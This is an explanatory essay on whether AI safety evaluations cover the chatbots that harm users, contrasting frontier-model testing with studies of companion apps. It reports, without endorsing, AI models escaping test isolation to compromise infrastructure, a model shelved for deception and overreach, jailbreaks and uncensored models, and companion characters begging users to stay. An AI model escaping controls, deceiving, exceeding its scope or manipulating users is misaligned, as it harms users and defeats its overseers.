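# Do AI safety evaluations test the systems that harm users?

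## What safety evaluations test, and what a sampling frame is

An AI safety evaluation is a structured test of whether an AI system can do, or tends to do, something harmful. AI companies run these tests before releasing a model, several governments have set up institutes to run them, and academic researchers frequently publish new test sets. Most of this work examines frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, which come from a handful of companies.

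The systems that people talk to are a larger and more varied group. They include ChatGPT and its competitors, hundreds of apps that offer an AI friend, girlfriend or husband, sites where users write and share their own AI characters, and models that hobbyists have altered so that they no longer refuse requests. Harm to users has been linked to more than one of these kinds of system. *Playing Games with My Heart* (Rauh, Blankvoort et al., 2026), a study of companion apps, lists suicides that press reports have linked to Character.AI and to the companion app Chai, and others that they have linked to ChatGPT.

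To judge whether the tested systems are a good sample of the systems that do harm, readers need some knowledge of how companies put chatbots together and a few terms from survey statistics.

### The layers of a chatbot product

Every chatbot product is built on a base model, a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, that training has adjusted until the model produces useful text. Some companies keep the weights on their own servers. Others publish them, making the model an open-weight model that anyone can download, run and modify.

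A person cannot talk to an AI model on its own. In *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026) reviewed 896 academic papers and more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents and found that the terms "model" and "system" were not clearly distinguished. The paper proposes defining a model as the trained parameters and their architecture, and a system as the model plus other components, including an interface for inputs and outputs. The European Union's AI Act makes a similar distinction. Its text, in *AI Act Documents*, says that models are essential components of AI systems, but that a model becomes a system only when other parts, such as a user interface, are added.

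*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes in unusual detail how Meta added those parts for one product, the AI characters that users can create and chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The team started from Llama 3.1 70B, an open-weight model that Meta published in 2024. The next layer was fine-tuning, further training that changes an existing model's behaviour. The team collected conversations from users and paid annotators, trained "reward models" to predict which of two replies people would prefer, and trained the chat model to produce replies that scored well. They gave users the new version, collected new conversations and repeated the process, producing 15 versions in all. They wanted to increase engagement. In week-long trials, the best versions raised one measure, roughly how regularly people used the characters, by 8.8%, and another, how much people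 used them, by 19.4%.

The developer gives the fine-tuned model a system prompt, a block of text that comes before every conversation and that the user normally does not see. In Meta's product, the model receives the system prompt, the instructions for the particular character (the persona), and the conversation so far, joined into one text. The same weights can produce a maths tutor or a jealous boyfriend, depending on the persona.

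Filters are separate programs, usually smaller models, that check the text going into or out of the main model. Meta's filters screened each character when a user created it, later screened the user's messages and the model's replies, and blocked whatever failed.

The product also adds memory. The model keeps nothing from one conversation to the next, so the product stores notes about the user and inserts them into later conversations. The companion app Replika also shows the user a "diary" kept by the character. Rauh and colleagues observe that this supports the illusion that the character goes on living while the app is closed.

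The last part is the interface, which in a companion app can include much more than a text box. Between them, the five apps that Rauh and colleagues examined offer synthetic voices, generated pictures, levels to advance through, shops, push notifications and paid subscriptions. One of them, Linky, includes slot-machine games.

A fault can enter at any of these layers, and courts have begun to ask which one. In a Chinese case that Sun and colleagues discuss, a court convicted the developers of AlienChat, a companion app, of producing obscene material. The court blamed the app's developers rather than the underlying model because it found that system-level components had elicited the behaviour.

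### One base model, three products

Products built on the same base model can differ widely, as those built on Llama do. One of them is Meta AI, Meta's general assistant. Nie and colleagues list it with ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, and cite the Llama paper for it. They say such assistants aim to be knowledgeable, helpful, truthful and harmless.

Meta's characters use the same family of models but are designed for conversation that people want to continue. The product is a character platform, where users create and share many characters. Independent companies also use open models. Character.AI, the best-known character platform, once trained its own models, but its chief executive has told *Wired* that it now relies more than ever on open models such as DeepSeek and Llama, according to Futurism's *Billion Dollar AI Company Gives Up on AGI*. A small company can build a single AI girlfriend to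 sell by downloading the same weights and writing a persona, without years of fine-tuning.

The remaining branch is the uncensored model, an open-weight model that someone has altered so that it no longer refuses harmful requests. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025) found 11,598 of them among more than 700,000 language models on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models. Of these, 2,820 used Meta's Llama architecture, more than any other. Other developers also use that architecture, so some of the 2,820 may not be built on Meta's weights. *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), which counted only original uncensored models, found 3,471. It also found that the share of new uncensored models built on Chinese base models, chiefly Alibaba's Qwen family, rose from 1% at the start of 2024 to 55% by the second quarter of 2025. Since then the Chinese and Western shares have stayed roughly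 level.

So one version of Llama declines to explain how to make a weapon, another plays a vampire who misses the user, and a third will answer nearly anything. Models can also be modified more than once. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) found that 21% of downloads on Hugging Face go to models derived by supervised fine-tuning, and that 7% go to models at least two rounds of modification away from the original.

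### What an evaluation examines

Ibrahim, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards interactive evaluations for interaction harms in human-AI systems*, define model evaluations broadly, as systematic empirical assessments of what AI models can do and how they behave. OpenAI and Anthropic have published policies that use evaluations to guide how they handle misuse and catastrophic risks, and governments have called for tests on risks ranging from discrimination to cyberattacks. *Safe for Whom?* (2025) divides evaluations into two kinds. Capability evaluations measure what a model can do, such as whether it can help someone break into a computer network. Propensity evaluations measure how it tends to behave, such as whether it flatters or deceives. Both kinds mostly test the model alone, one prompt and one response at a time.

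*A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (Gaikwad, 2026) reports a small experiment that shows the usual procedure from start to finish. Gaikwad took 100 harmful requests from HarmBench, a public test set, translated them from English into five other languages, and gave all the versions to a small Llama model. A second model then labelled each answer safe or unsafe. Gaikwad dropped the copyright requests because they turned out to measure whether the model could write fluent Yoruba song lyrics, which left 75 requests in each language. The model gave no unsafe answers in English, but gave 35 in 375 attempts (9.3%) across the other five languages. No Yoruba speaker checked the Yoruba labels, and Gaikwad offers the result as an existence proof, putting no weight on the percentage for any single language. Still, an evaluator using only the English prompts would have correctly reported no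 unsafe answers in English and missed the 35 answers labelled unsafe in the other languages.

The evaluator also has to choose which layer to test. *Online Harms AI Audit* (Steel, Owen and Bridgman, 2026), a McGill University brief on chatbots sold in Canada, describes three options.

- The model carries whatever safety training has put into its weights. Outsiders can test it directly only if they can download it.
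- The developer system is the model behind an API, the technical interface through which other companies' software sends it text. This is the seller's thinnest version, often with few filters or none, and for a closed model it is the nearest that outsiders can get to the model itself.
- The consumer system is the website or app that the public uses, tied to a logged-in account, with the seller's filters, hidden prompts and age checks in place.

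An API suits evaluators because a script can send it thousands of prompts overnight. But the answers may differ from those a user of the app would get, and the model may differ too. The McGill team found that ChatGPT's app mostly served a smaller model than the one they had tested through the API.

Testing a consumer product is slower. Rauh and colleagues studied five companion apps by buying subscriptions, installing the apps on factory-reset phones and following a script through three stages: signing up, using the free version, and using the paid features. They also left each app alone for 4 hours and then for 25, recorded the notifications it sent, and reopened it. A test of Llama alone would have missed these notifications, because the model does not send them. After the first stage, two researchers annotated each app separately and then compared their annotations.

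### A survey that leaves people out

Choosing what to test is a sampling problem, a kind of problem survey statisticians have long studied. Their terms are easiest to learn from an example of a survey.

The United States runs a continuous telephone survey of adults' health, the Behavioral Risk Factor Surveillance System. Fewer people answer the phone each year, and web surveys are cheaper. Hsia, Zhao and Town (2020), in *Estimating Undercoverage Bias of Internet Users*, used answers from 402,578 people in 2017 to estimate the bias that would result from moving the survey online.

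The target population is everyone the researchers want to draw conclusions about, here American adults living outside institutions. The sampling frame is the list from which they pick people to question. For a web survey, the frame is in effect internet users, so it leaves out the 15.0% of adults who had not used the internet in the past month. Coverage error arises when the frame leaves out part of the population or includes entries that do not belong, such as disconnected numbers in a telephone directory.

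Leaving out 15% of people might sound tolerable. But 38.2% of the adults without internet use described their health as fair or poor, against 14.8% of internet users. The true figure for all adults was 18.3%, so a web survey would have come out 3.5 percentage points too low, an understatement of about a fifth. The size of the error follows from a short formula:

*error = share left out × (rate among those covered − rate among those left out)*

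Here that is 0.15 × (14.8 − 38.2) = −3.5 points.

The error is large only when a frame leaves out a large share of people and they differ a lot from the people it covers. Half of Americans aged 75 and over did not use the internet, but they binge-drank at about the same low rate as those who did, and the error for that question in that age group was 0.3 points. The direction of the error can also change. Among all adults, internet users binge-drank more than non-users, so a web survey would have overestimated binge drinking. A frame can therefore be adequate for one question and bad for another. Surveying ten times as many internet users would make the estimate more precise but would not correct this error.

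In the same figures, adults who did not use the internet made up 15% of all adults but about 31% of those in fair or poor health ((0.15 × 38.2) ÷ 18.3). A web survey would therefore cover 85% of adults but only about 69% of those in fair or poor health, the group it is most important for a health survey to reach.

A sampling frame can also become outdated as the population changes. Landline telephone numbers once gave American surveys a good list of households. But mobile-only households grew from 7.2% of the total in 2004 to 40.6% in 2012, according to *Advancing Research on Racial–Ethnic Health Disparities*, and by then their members smoked and binge-drank more than people with landlines.

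### Applying the terms to AI

The target population for this question is all AI systems in use, weighted by how much people use them. The weighting matters because many models can together get little use. Eleven thousand uncensored models on a website might or might not get less use in total than one popular assistant.

No complete list of these systems exists, so every evaluator works from a partial frame, usually without calling it one. Many use the set of well-known models with an API. Rauh and colleagues built their frame by hand, starting with an earlier survey of companion apps and adding the search results for "ai companion" in the Irish and British Google Play stores in November 2025. This gave them a list of over 130 apps, from which they took the five with the most users that fitted their definition. Their frame is a careful one for popular Android companion apps, but it leaves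 out apps that exist only on the web or on iPhones and, by design, general assistants and downloaded models.

Gaikwad warns that an evaluation can be valid on its own terms yet provide no information about a population it never examined, and takes examples from medicine. Manufacturers calibrated pulse oximeters, the clips that read blood oxygen through a fingertip, mostly on light-skinned people. The devices missed dangerously low oxygen nearly three times as often in Black patients as in white ones. Gaikwad is concerned with the languages and kinds of harm that benchmarks omit, but the same reasoning applies when they omit a class of product. Under the formula, this does damage only if the omitted products are both widely used and different from those tested.

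Comparing how much harm different systems do requires harm rates. A harm rate is the number of harmful events divided by exposure, which is how much people use a system, counted in users, hours or conversations. Test scores often look like harm rates but measure something else. *Real-World AI Evaluation* (2026) gives the example of an "11% hallucination rate", a figure that rarely comes with an explanation of what it is 11% of, for whom, or under which conditions. If a model gives unsafe answers to a third of an evaluator's hostile prompts, nobody can convert that result into injuries per million hours without knowing how often real users write similar prompts.

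Measuring exposure in hours or in users can also change how systems compare. Suppose people spend two hours a day with a companion app and ten minutes a day with an assistant. If both cause the same harm per hour, the companion app causes twelve times as much harm per user.

### An invented example

The numbers below are invented. They split 100 million hours of chatbot use among three classes of similar systems, which statisticians call strata.

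| Class of system | Hours of use | Harms per million hours | Harms | Share of all harms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General assistants | 90 million | 1 | 90 | 39% |
| Companion apps | 8 million | 10 | 80 | 35% |
| Uncensored models | 2 million | 30 | 60 | 26% |
| All systems | 100 million | 2.3 | 230 | 100% |

An evaluator who tests only assistants covers 90% of use but 39% of harm. Perfect tests would find a harm rate of 1 per million hours, while the rate over all systems is 2.3, a shortfall of 1.3. The survey formula gives the same result. The omitted classes account for a tenth of the hours and have a combined rate of 14 harms per million hours, so the error is 0.1 × (1 − 14) = −1.3.

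Assistants still do more harm than either other class, so the table is not a case against testing them. An evaluator who could test only one class might well pick assistants. How to split a budget over all three depends on harm, costs, and what each test can change.

The result is also sensitive to the rates. If the rate for companion apps were 2 instead of 10 and the rate for uncensored models were 3 instead of 30, assistants would account for 80% of the harm. The table counts a bad night and a death as equal harms, and it does not specify whose harm counts. *Uncensored Open-weight Models* found 1,643 applications on GitHub, a site for sharing software, that were built on uncensored models, and classed a quarter of them as explicitly malicious. A malware generator mostly harms people other than its users.

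A high harm rate also doesn't show that the product causes the harm. Adults who didn't use the internet were in worse health partly because they were older. In the same way, if lonely or ill people are more likely to take up companion apps, those apps will have a high harm rate even if they behave no worse than an assistant. The coverage error is the same whether or not the apps cause the harm, but redesigning them would help less if they don't.

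The dispute over testing is about the real hours and rates for that table, and people who disagree about them tend to disagree about where testing should start. Some think evaluators should test the most capable models first, because new dangers appear in them first and other developers build on them. Others think evaluators should test the products people use, because the added layers and months of conversation can create or prevent harm in ways that a test of the model alone will miss. A third group thinks researchers should measure harm across the whole population of systems before anyone chooses what to test, because without that measurement nobody knows which systems the present tests leave out or how much harm those systems do.

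## The case for testing the most capable models first

Evaluators who start with frontier models can accept that ordinary chatbots harm people now. They hold that skilled testing is scarce and does the most good where dangerous abilities first appear. The largest AI companies, several government institutes and some independent evaluators work on this basis. They argue that the worst possible harms are severe, that frontier tests give advance warning, that one repair can reach many products, and that a large laboratory is able to act on a result.

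### Which systems and harms they test

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet Californian and European rules for advanced models, starts from the size of the harm. It covers "systemic" risks, including the risk that a model materially contributes to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage in a single incident. OpenAI currently counts four kinds:

- cyber offence, meaning large and sophisticated attacks on computer systems;
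- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons;
- harmful manipulation, such as influence operations and election interference;
- loss of control, when people can no longer reliably direct, change or shut down a model.

OpenAI sorts models into tiers of ability. A model in the lowest cyber tier gives about as much help as public sources do, or helps with known methods of attack. A model in the highest tier can find unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems and write working attacks on them without human help. Before a release, OpenAI tests whether the model may have reached a new tier, and weighs the scores with other evidence, such as attempts by human experts to misuse the model. The company does not release the model if the risk remaining after safeguards is too high.

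The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) counted at least 12 companies with safety frameworks for frontier AI, more than double the number a year earlier. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes safeguards on frontier models as a defence against high-severity harms, especially to national security and public safety. METR, a non-profit evaluator, first proposed "responsible scaling policies", in which a developer commits in advance to stronger safeguards as its models become more capable. OpenAI drew on this proposal.

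Government institutes have a similar focus. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested frontier systems since November 2023 in areas "critical to national security and public safety", according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on mathematics, software engineering, scientific knowledge and hacking.

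The institutes do test open-weight models, but they look for the most capable ones. AISI says it chose GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro for *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* because each was a candidate for the best open-weight model for hacking when it was released. An evaluator who follows that rule will seldom test an older model that someone has fine-tuned to role-play as a girlfriend.

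OpenAI's four categories do not include self-harm, emotional reliance on a chatbot or the safety of minors. When OpenAI discusses harmful manipulation, it has coordinated campaigns in mind, and it believes that monitoring after release may deal with them better than testing before release. The company does work on harms to individual users. In October 2025 it announced that it would add emotional reliance and mental health emergencies to its standard tests for new models, which already covered suicide and self-harm. It publishes such results in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. OpenAI's *Safety* news page also lists a community safety report and new protections for teenagers from October 2026.

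The framework requires OpenAI to hold back a model if testing shows that its systemic risk is too high, but it has no matching rule for a model that responds badly to a suicidal teenager.

### Severity

The worst harms an AI model might cause are larger than any in incident databases, so researchers cannot estimate their likelihood by counting past cases. Suppose that four years pass without an AI-assisted catastrophe, and that the chance of one is the same each year, *p*. The probability of four years without a catastrophe is then (1 − *p*)⁴, which stays above 5% until *p* reaches 53%. By the usual statistical standard, such a record cannot rule out a 50% chance of catastrophe each year. In practice the chance would also change as models gained new abilities, so the record would be an even weaker guide to future risk. In frontier testing, evaluators instead check whether a model has the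 abilities that a catastrophe would require.

A model with a dangerous ability is still far from causing a disaster, and the tests measure even the ability imprecisely. OpenAI acknowledges that some of them can help rule out that a model has reached a capability threshold but cannot establish that it has. It has therefore treated models as dangerous when it could not show otherwise. Bengio and colleagues report that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models could help with biological weapons. A critic can fairly object that this reasoning would justify any amount of testing if the imagined harm were terrible enough.

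The best reply is that some of the relevant behaviour has already occurred. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes how the company's models, running with reduced safeguards in an internal hacking test, got past the controls that isolated them and compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and of Hugging Face's systems. Nobody had told them to attack Hugging Face. The episode is evidence that loss of control can happen with current models, although it is also an example of a safety test causing harm.

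However, a threshold defined by single incidents misses harm that accumulates across many. An attack that killed sixty people would pass OpenAI's 50-death mark, but sixty suicides over a year, each after separate conversations with the same product, would not. Grave harm also doesn't always require a frontier model. Bengio and colleagues report that modified open-weight image generators have become the most common tools for making AI-generated child sexual abuse material. Severity is a good reason to reserve some testing for frontier models, but how much depends on a probability that nobody has measured.

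### Early warning

Abilities that appear first in closed frontier models reach open-weight models some months later. Users can strip those models of their safeguards and run them where the developer can't monitor them. If evaluators find a dangerous ability in a frontier model, they can warn everyone else before it reaches open-weight models. AISI calls this interval "preparation time" for people who defend computer networks, and OpenAI calls it a "defender's window".

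The length of the interval depends on what researchers compare. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) used a general index of ability and measured the time between each open-weight release and the first day a publicly available closed model had matched its score. The research group Epoch AI made a similar comparison with its own general index, while *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Lee and Barry, 2026) used an Epoch index of hacking ability. AISI gave models 70 short hacking tasks and had them attack simulated networks, including a 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours.

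| Source | Date of estimate | Ability compared | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bengio and colleagues | November 2025 | General | Less than a year |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | General | 4 months on average |
| AISI | Mid-2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Lee and Barry | October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka | December 2026 | General | 3 months for the leading open-weight model, 6 for the leading American one |

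Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was the leading open-weight model in Raschka's comparison. It was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November and 93 days behind by 3 December. AISI found that the lag in hacking, which was 6 to 10 months through most of 2025, had since shortened.

General scores may make open-weight models look closer to the frontier than they are in the abilities that matter most here. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 benchmarks and found that open models lagged by 4 to 6 months on public benchmarks but by 8 to 10 months on private ones, whose questions developers cannot see. Kimi K3, an earlier Moonshot model, was 95 days behind at its release by Raschka's measure. But when the American and British institutes tested it on 41 hacking tasks, it never achieved the most serious outcome, which was to run code of its choice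 on the target. The best closed models, with their safeguards off, did so on an average of 20 tasks, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. The notice can also be longer than these estimates suggest, because Raschka counts from a model's public release and laboratories test models privately before then.

Serious hacking ability has since reached open-weight models. In *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, Ament, Edelman and colleagues (2026) gave Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet delivered to users. The model turned them into working attacks on six releases of the browser, at roughly $1,000 each.

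Safeguards do not spread in the same way. SaferAI, a non-profit, gave GLM-5.2 a series of hacking and biology tasks, and the model refused none of them. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI could not finish the hacking test, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. AISI found that DeepSeek V4-Pro refused a few tasks but did them when the testers asked again. NIST, the American standards agency that houses CAISI, found that GLM-5.2 resisted manipulation better than other Chinese open-weight models, but noted that people who run an open-weight model themselves can get around its safeguards anyway. A high refusal rate in frontier models therefore does not show that the open-weight models that follow will be safe.

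Evaluators can answer this objection by testing each model with and without safeguards. In *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) argued that companies should do both, and found that most reported only one. Results with safeguards apply only to that company's model, but results without them show what the model can do and therefore what open-weight models may soon be able to do.

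A warning also has to reach someone who will act on it. In June 2026 leaders of the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, warned that AI would dramatically accelerate cyber threats within months. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reported that political infighting in Washington and confusion over how to measure the risk were hampering preparations. Since then there has been some response. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) describes people and resources pouring into repairs after a wave of serious software flaws in October, and takes the strain on emergency responders as a sign that the system is working. Defenders can at least use a warning about hacking, because they know to find the flaws and fix them.

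Most of the warning time for companion apps has already passed, because Meta's characters were built from a 2024 model. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes a finding from August 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer's graphics card match frontier performance within a year. An app can keep a lonely person talking late into the night without an ability that appeared at the frontier this autumn. A future gain in persuasion might make such apps more dangerous, and a frontier test could then give months of notice. But OpenAI calls its work on manipulation exploratory, so tests for manipulation are much less developed than tests for hacking.

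### Upstream reach

When many products use one model, testing each product separately can mean finding the same fault repeatedly. A company that supplies its model through an API can correct the model once, and every app that uses the current version gets the fix. The Next Web reports that the non-profit Far.ai found hundreds of universal jailbreaks, prompts that defeat a model's refusals across many kinds of request, in xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. xAI and Google can patch these models for everyone who uses them.

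The makers of an open-weight model cannot change copies that people have already downloaded. AISI lists this stability as a benefit, saying that open-weight models offer "a dependable base that providers can't change or deprecate". But it also means that a developer can keep using last year's version and never accept a safety fix. Developers can also remove safeguards by fine-tuning. Bengio and colleagues cite research in which fewer than 100 training examples reversed "unlearning", a method meant to remove harmful knowledge from a model.

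Some upstream repairs are harder to undo. If a developer removes dangerous material from the data before training, the model never learns it, and Bengio and colleagues find evidence that this protects open-weight models more robustly. Filtering seems to work better against complex abilities, such as helping to develop a weapon, than against simple ones, such as writing offensive text, so it suits the harms in OpenAI's framework. It is unlikely to do much to stop a companion chatbot from flattering users or begging them not to leave, because a model can learn both from ordinary fiction and conversation.

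The argument also favours testing the models that most products use, and these need not be the most capable. Character.AI and the makers of uncensored models, for instance, use open models such as Llama, so a fix to Claude or GPT-6 doesn't directly change their products. Bengio and colleagues note that developers of open models often learn from improvements in closed ones, so frontier work can still help indirectly, but only if those developers choose to copy the improvements. An evaluator who most wanted fixes to spread to downstream products would rank base models by the number of people using products built on them, and would test some models that are not at the frontier.

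### Ability to act

OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* describes dealing with each risk according to "its impact and how much we can affect it today". Large laboratories can affect risks a great deal because they employ safety teams, control access to their models and can delay a release. They used this influence in two decisions in 2026.

On 28 September, just before its developer conference, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said in a statement that the model had shown high levels of deception and had gone beyond what users asked without checking back (quoted in Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). OpenAI withheld the model because of results about its tendencies as well as its abilities.

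In April, Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview because of a leap in the model's hacking ability, giving access to selected organisations so that they could secure their software. AISI's tests support the concern, since Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 showed some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that the institute had seen. Ho (2026) reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* and found a real advance in exploiting software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but a less certain gain in finding them. In June, Anthropic publicly released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model. The restriction had therefore given defenders access to such a model about two months before the public.

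Developers of open-weight models have less room to act, because they can't withhold a model's weights once they are public. Z.ai announced in August that it would hold back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks because of the model's hacking ability, and would give selected security partners access in the meantime, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

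Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, approves of OpenAI's choice but objects that a private company should not be the one to make it. A company loses customers when it waits, and its competitors may not wait. OpenAI also intends to build later versions of GPT-6 on the same base model, and the public has to trust the company to correct the faults. The previous version was already on sale when AISI reported that, in simulations, it carried out unauthorised attacks at a higher rate than earlier OpenAI models. These are serious objections to leaving the decision with the company, but they do not weaken the case for the tests, because a regulator with the power to block a release would need the same results.

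What a laboratory can do depends on the harm. Both decisions concerned dangers that the companies could reduce by withholding a model. A laboratory that runs a general assistant can also change how the assistant answers every distressed user. It has far less power over another company's companion app, because that company controls the persona, memory and notifications.

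## The case for testing the products people use

Advocates of product testing think a company's choices about persona, memory and notifications can matter as much as the underlying model. They would test a finished product with a particular user over time. On this view, a depressed adult who confides in a "therapist" character every night is using a different system from a pupil who asks the same model about algebra.

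The view is that the layers around a model can themselves cause harm, and that some harm comes from repetition and so isn't contained in any single reply. Researchers have gathered much more evidence about harm from the layers than about harm from repetition.

### Harm without a bad reply

Ibrahim and colleagues write about "interaction harms", changes in people's behaviour, beliefs or relationships that develop through repeated exchanges with an AI system. Their example is a college student who talks to an AI companion every day for several months. The companion gradually shapes the student's decisions and emotional dependence, but an evaluator who scored its replies one at a time would miss this because each one passes a standard safety test.

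Replies can do harm through repetition. A slight bias in one answer may hardly matter, but a manager who sees it in hundreds of answers may start to hire differently. Very empathetic replies can be harmless in one exchange but lead to an unhealthy attachment over many. Some behaviour, such as a chatbot expressing human desires, appears only after a few turns. That problem is easier to deal with than the student's case, because the late reply is itself faulty and a longer test of the bare model would catch it.

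Ibrahim and colleagues also object that current tests assume one universal user. Researchers and online workers write most of the prompts, but a teenager and an engineer use chatbots differently, and models adjust their answers to whoever seems to be asking. In research they cite, models' refusals of dangerous requests varied with who the user appeared to be. Tests also measure a model's output, although the harm lies in its effect on someone. Finding manipulative language in a reply doesn't show that it changed anyone's decision.

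In 2023, Weidinger and colleagues proposed in *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* that testing cover three levels: what a model can do, what happens when people use it, and how it affects society. They also reviewed the safety tests of the time and found that most assessed individual responses to prompts. Ibrahim and colleagues later described much the same gap.

Each evaluation would start from a scenario, such as a person who relies on an empathetic chatbot for mental health support and puts off seeing a professional. The evaluator would set out how the model's properties are suspected to shape its behaviour, and how that behaviour affects the person. The evaluator would then measure the effect, using measures such as how often people follow the chatbot's suggestions, whether they disclose private information when it asks, and how they score on established psychological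 questionnaires.

Getting the data is difficult. Companies' chat logs record real behaviour on a huge scale, and one study paired millions of ChatGPT conversations with repeated surveys of users. But companies rarely share their logs, and logs alone seldom establish causes. Experiments with volunteers can establish causes, but it would be unethical to try to make a lonely teenager dependent on a chatbot. In such cases, Ibrahim and colleagues suggest using a language model to simulate users, but warn that these simulations oversimplify marginalised groups.

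A full study of every product would be too expensive. But once an experiment has linked a pattern of wording to an effect on people, evaluators can go back to cheap, single-prompt tests to look for that pattern. Ibrahim and colleagues propose this programme but do not carry it out, and the product tests that others have run are shorter and simpler than the ones they describe.

### Five apps, screen by screen

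Britain's AI Security Institute mostly tests frontier models, but it funded one of the most detailed product tests, a study of Replika, Linky, Paradot, HiWaifu and Nomi by Rauh and colleagues. They adapted a method that software researchers have used since the 1990s, in which inspectors check an interface against a list of faults. In each app, one researcher followed a script from signing up to the paid features, trying voice, memory, games and every settings page along the way, then went through the steps to cancel the subscription.

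The team recorded 276 "dark patterns", interface designs that, intentionally or not, steer users' choices or the information they get in ways that benefit the designer and disadvantage the user. Of these, 87 concerned information, such as unclear prices or a claim that a character had "infinite" memory. Another 100 concerned choices, such as a large "subscribe" button beside a tiny X, and 89 concerned neither. The team also counted 171 instances of anthropomorphism, in which the app presented its character as having feelings, a past or a physical life, along with 55 instances of stereotyping or erotica and 65 technical faults.

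| App | Dark patterns in information | Dark patterns in choices | Anthropomorphism | Stereotyping and erotica |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HiWaifu | 14 | 21 | 19 | 3 |
| Linky | 14 | 20 | 18 | 33 |
| Nomi | 15 | 22 | 25 | 4 |
| Paradot | 18 | 13 | 58 | 13 |
| Replika | 26 | 24 | 51 | 2 |

These numbers are a poor measure of how dangerous each app is. An app with more screens gives inspectors more to record, and a tiny X button counts the same as the incest-themed characters on Linky's opening screen.

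The study's counts help show where the problems lie. Of the 171 instances of anthropomorphism, 67 were in the interface and 84 were in text or pictures from a model. The researchers couldn't place the other 20. A test of the model alone would have missed at least 67 instances, along with the subscription screens. In some places the interface and the model work together. Replika shows the character's avatar behind the subscription page, and the character responds warmly when the user buys things for it. When the researchers wrote that they were about to unsubscribe and delete the app, Nomi's character begged them to stay.

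Outsiders can often test only the product itself. According to AI Accountability Lab's *AI Companions* (2026), a policy brief from the group behind the study, the apps do not disclose which language models they use. An evaluator would therefore not know which model's safety results to look up.

Rauh and colleagues did not measure how users respond to these designs. Their longest break from an app was 25 hours, so they could observe attempts to create attachment but not dependence itself. The tester registered as a man looking for a woman, which may have affected how much erotica appeared. Annotators disagreed on 23 of the 276 dark patterns (about 8%) and on 12% of those outside the two main headings. They often disagreed about when ordinary marketing becomes manipulation.

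As a check, the team collected 13,984 reviews from the Google Play Store. For each app and each behaviour, they took the 20 reviews closest to a description of the behaviour and counted how many actually reported it. The differences between apps were similar to those in the walkthroughs. This suggests the testers saw much the same products as paying customers, though people who write reviews may not be typical users.

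### Testers in the role of a user

Common Sense Media, an American non-profit that rates media and technology for children, does more to imitate particular users. Under its current method, described in *How we conduct AI risk assessments*, testers take on teenage personas, from curious to vulnerable to provocative. Where possible they use teenagers' accounts with the protections switched on, and they often repeat a prompt to see how much the answers vary.

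The testers then rate each harm by likelihood and severity. A severe harm makes a product "unacceptable" even if they judge it infrequent, while a negligible harm that they expect every time counts as low risk. They don't average the ratings, because that would let good performance elsewhere cancel out a life-threatening failure. They currently require a product to detect at least 95% of clear disclosures of a crisis. The final rating still depends on the judgement of researchers and outside experts. The makers of some tested products help fund the work, but the organisation controls what it publishes.

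In an earlier round of testing, Common Sense Media's *AI Companions Decoded* (2025) covered Character.AI, Nomi, Replika and others, and concluded that nobody under 18 should use such apps. Its *AI Risk Assessment* (2025) of Character.AI has the most useful finding for the argument about layers. The service refused many typed prompts from teenagers' accounts, although testers still obtained sexual and dangerous replies. When they switched to voice, some had conversations that seemed to have no safeguards at all. An evaluator who only sent text to the model would not have discovered this.

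In its *AI Risk Assessment* (November 2025), Common Sense Media reported tests of four general assistants (ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Meta AI) as sources of mental health support, again using teenagers' accounts. The assistants often gave suitable, apparently scripted answers to a single clear prompt, but did much worse in longer exchanges, where they missed scattered warning signs.

In *No license required*, written for the U.S. PIRG Education Fund and the Consumer Federation of America, two consumer groups, Hengesbach and Winters (2026) recorded this kind of decline message by message. They tested four therapist characters and one psychiatrist character on Character.AI, all among the most used of their kind, with between 1.3 million and 7.3 million interactions each. One researcher played the same invented adult with every character. This adult had anxiety and depression and was unhappy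 with a recent switch to Prozac. Each conversation lasted about 100 to 200 messages.

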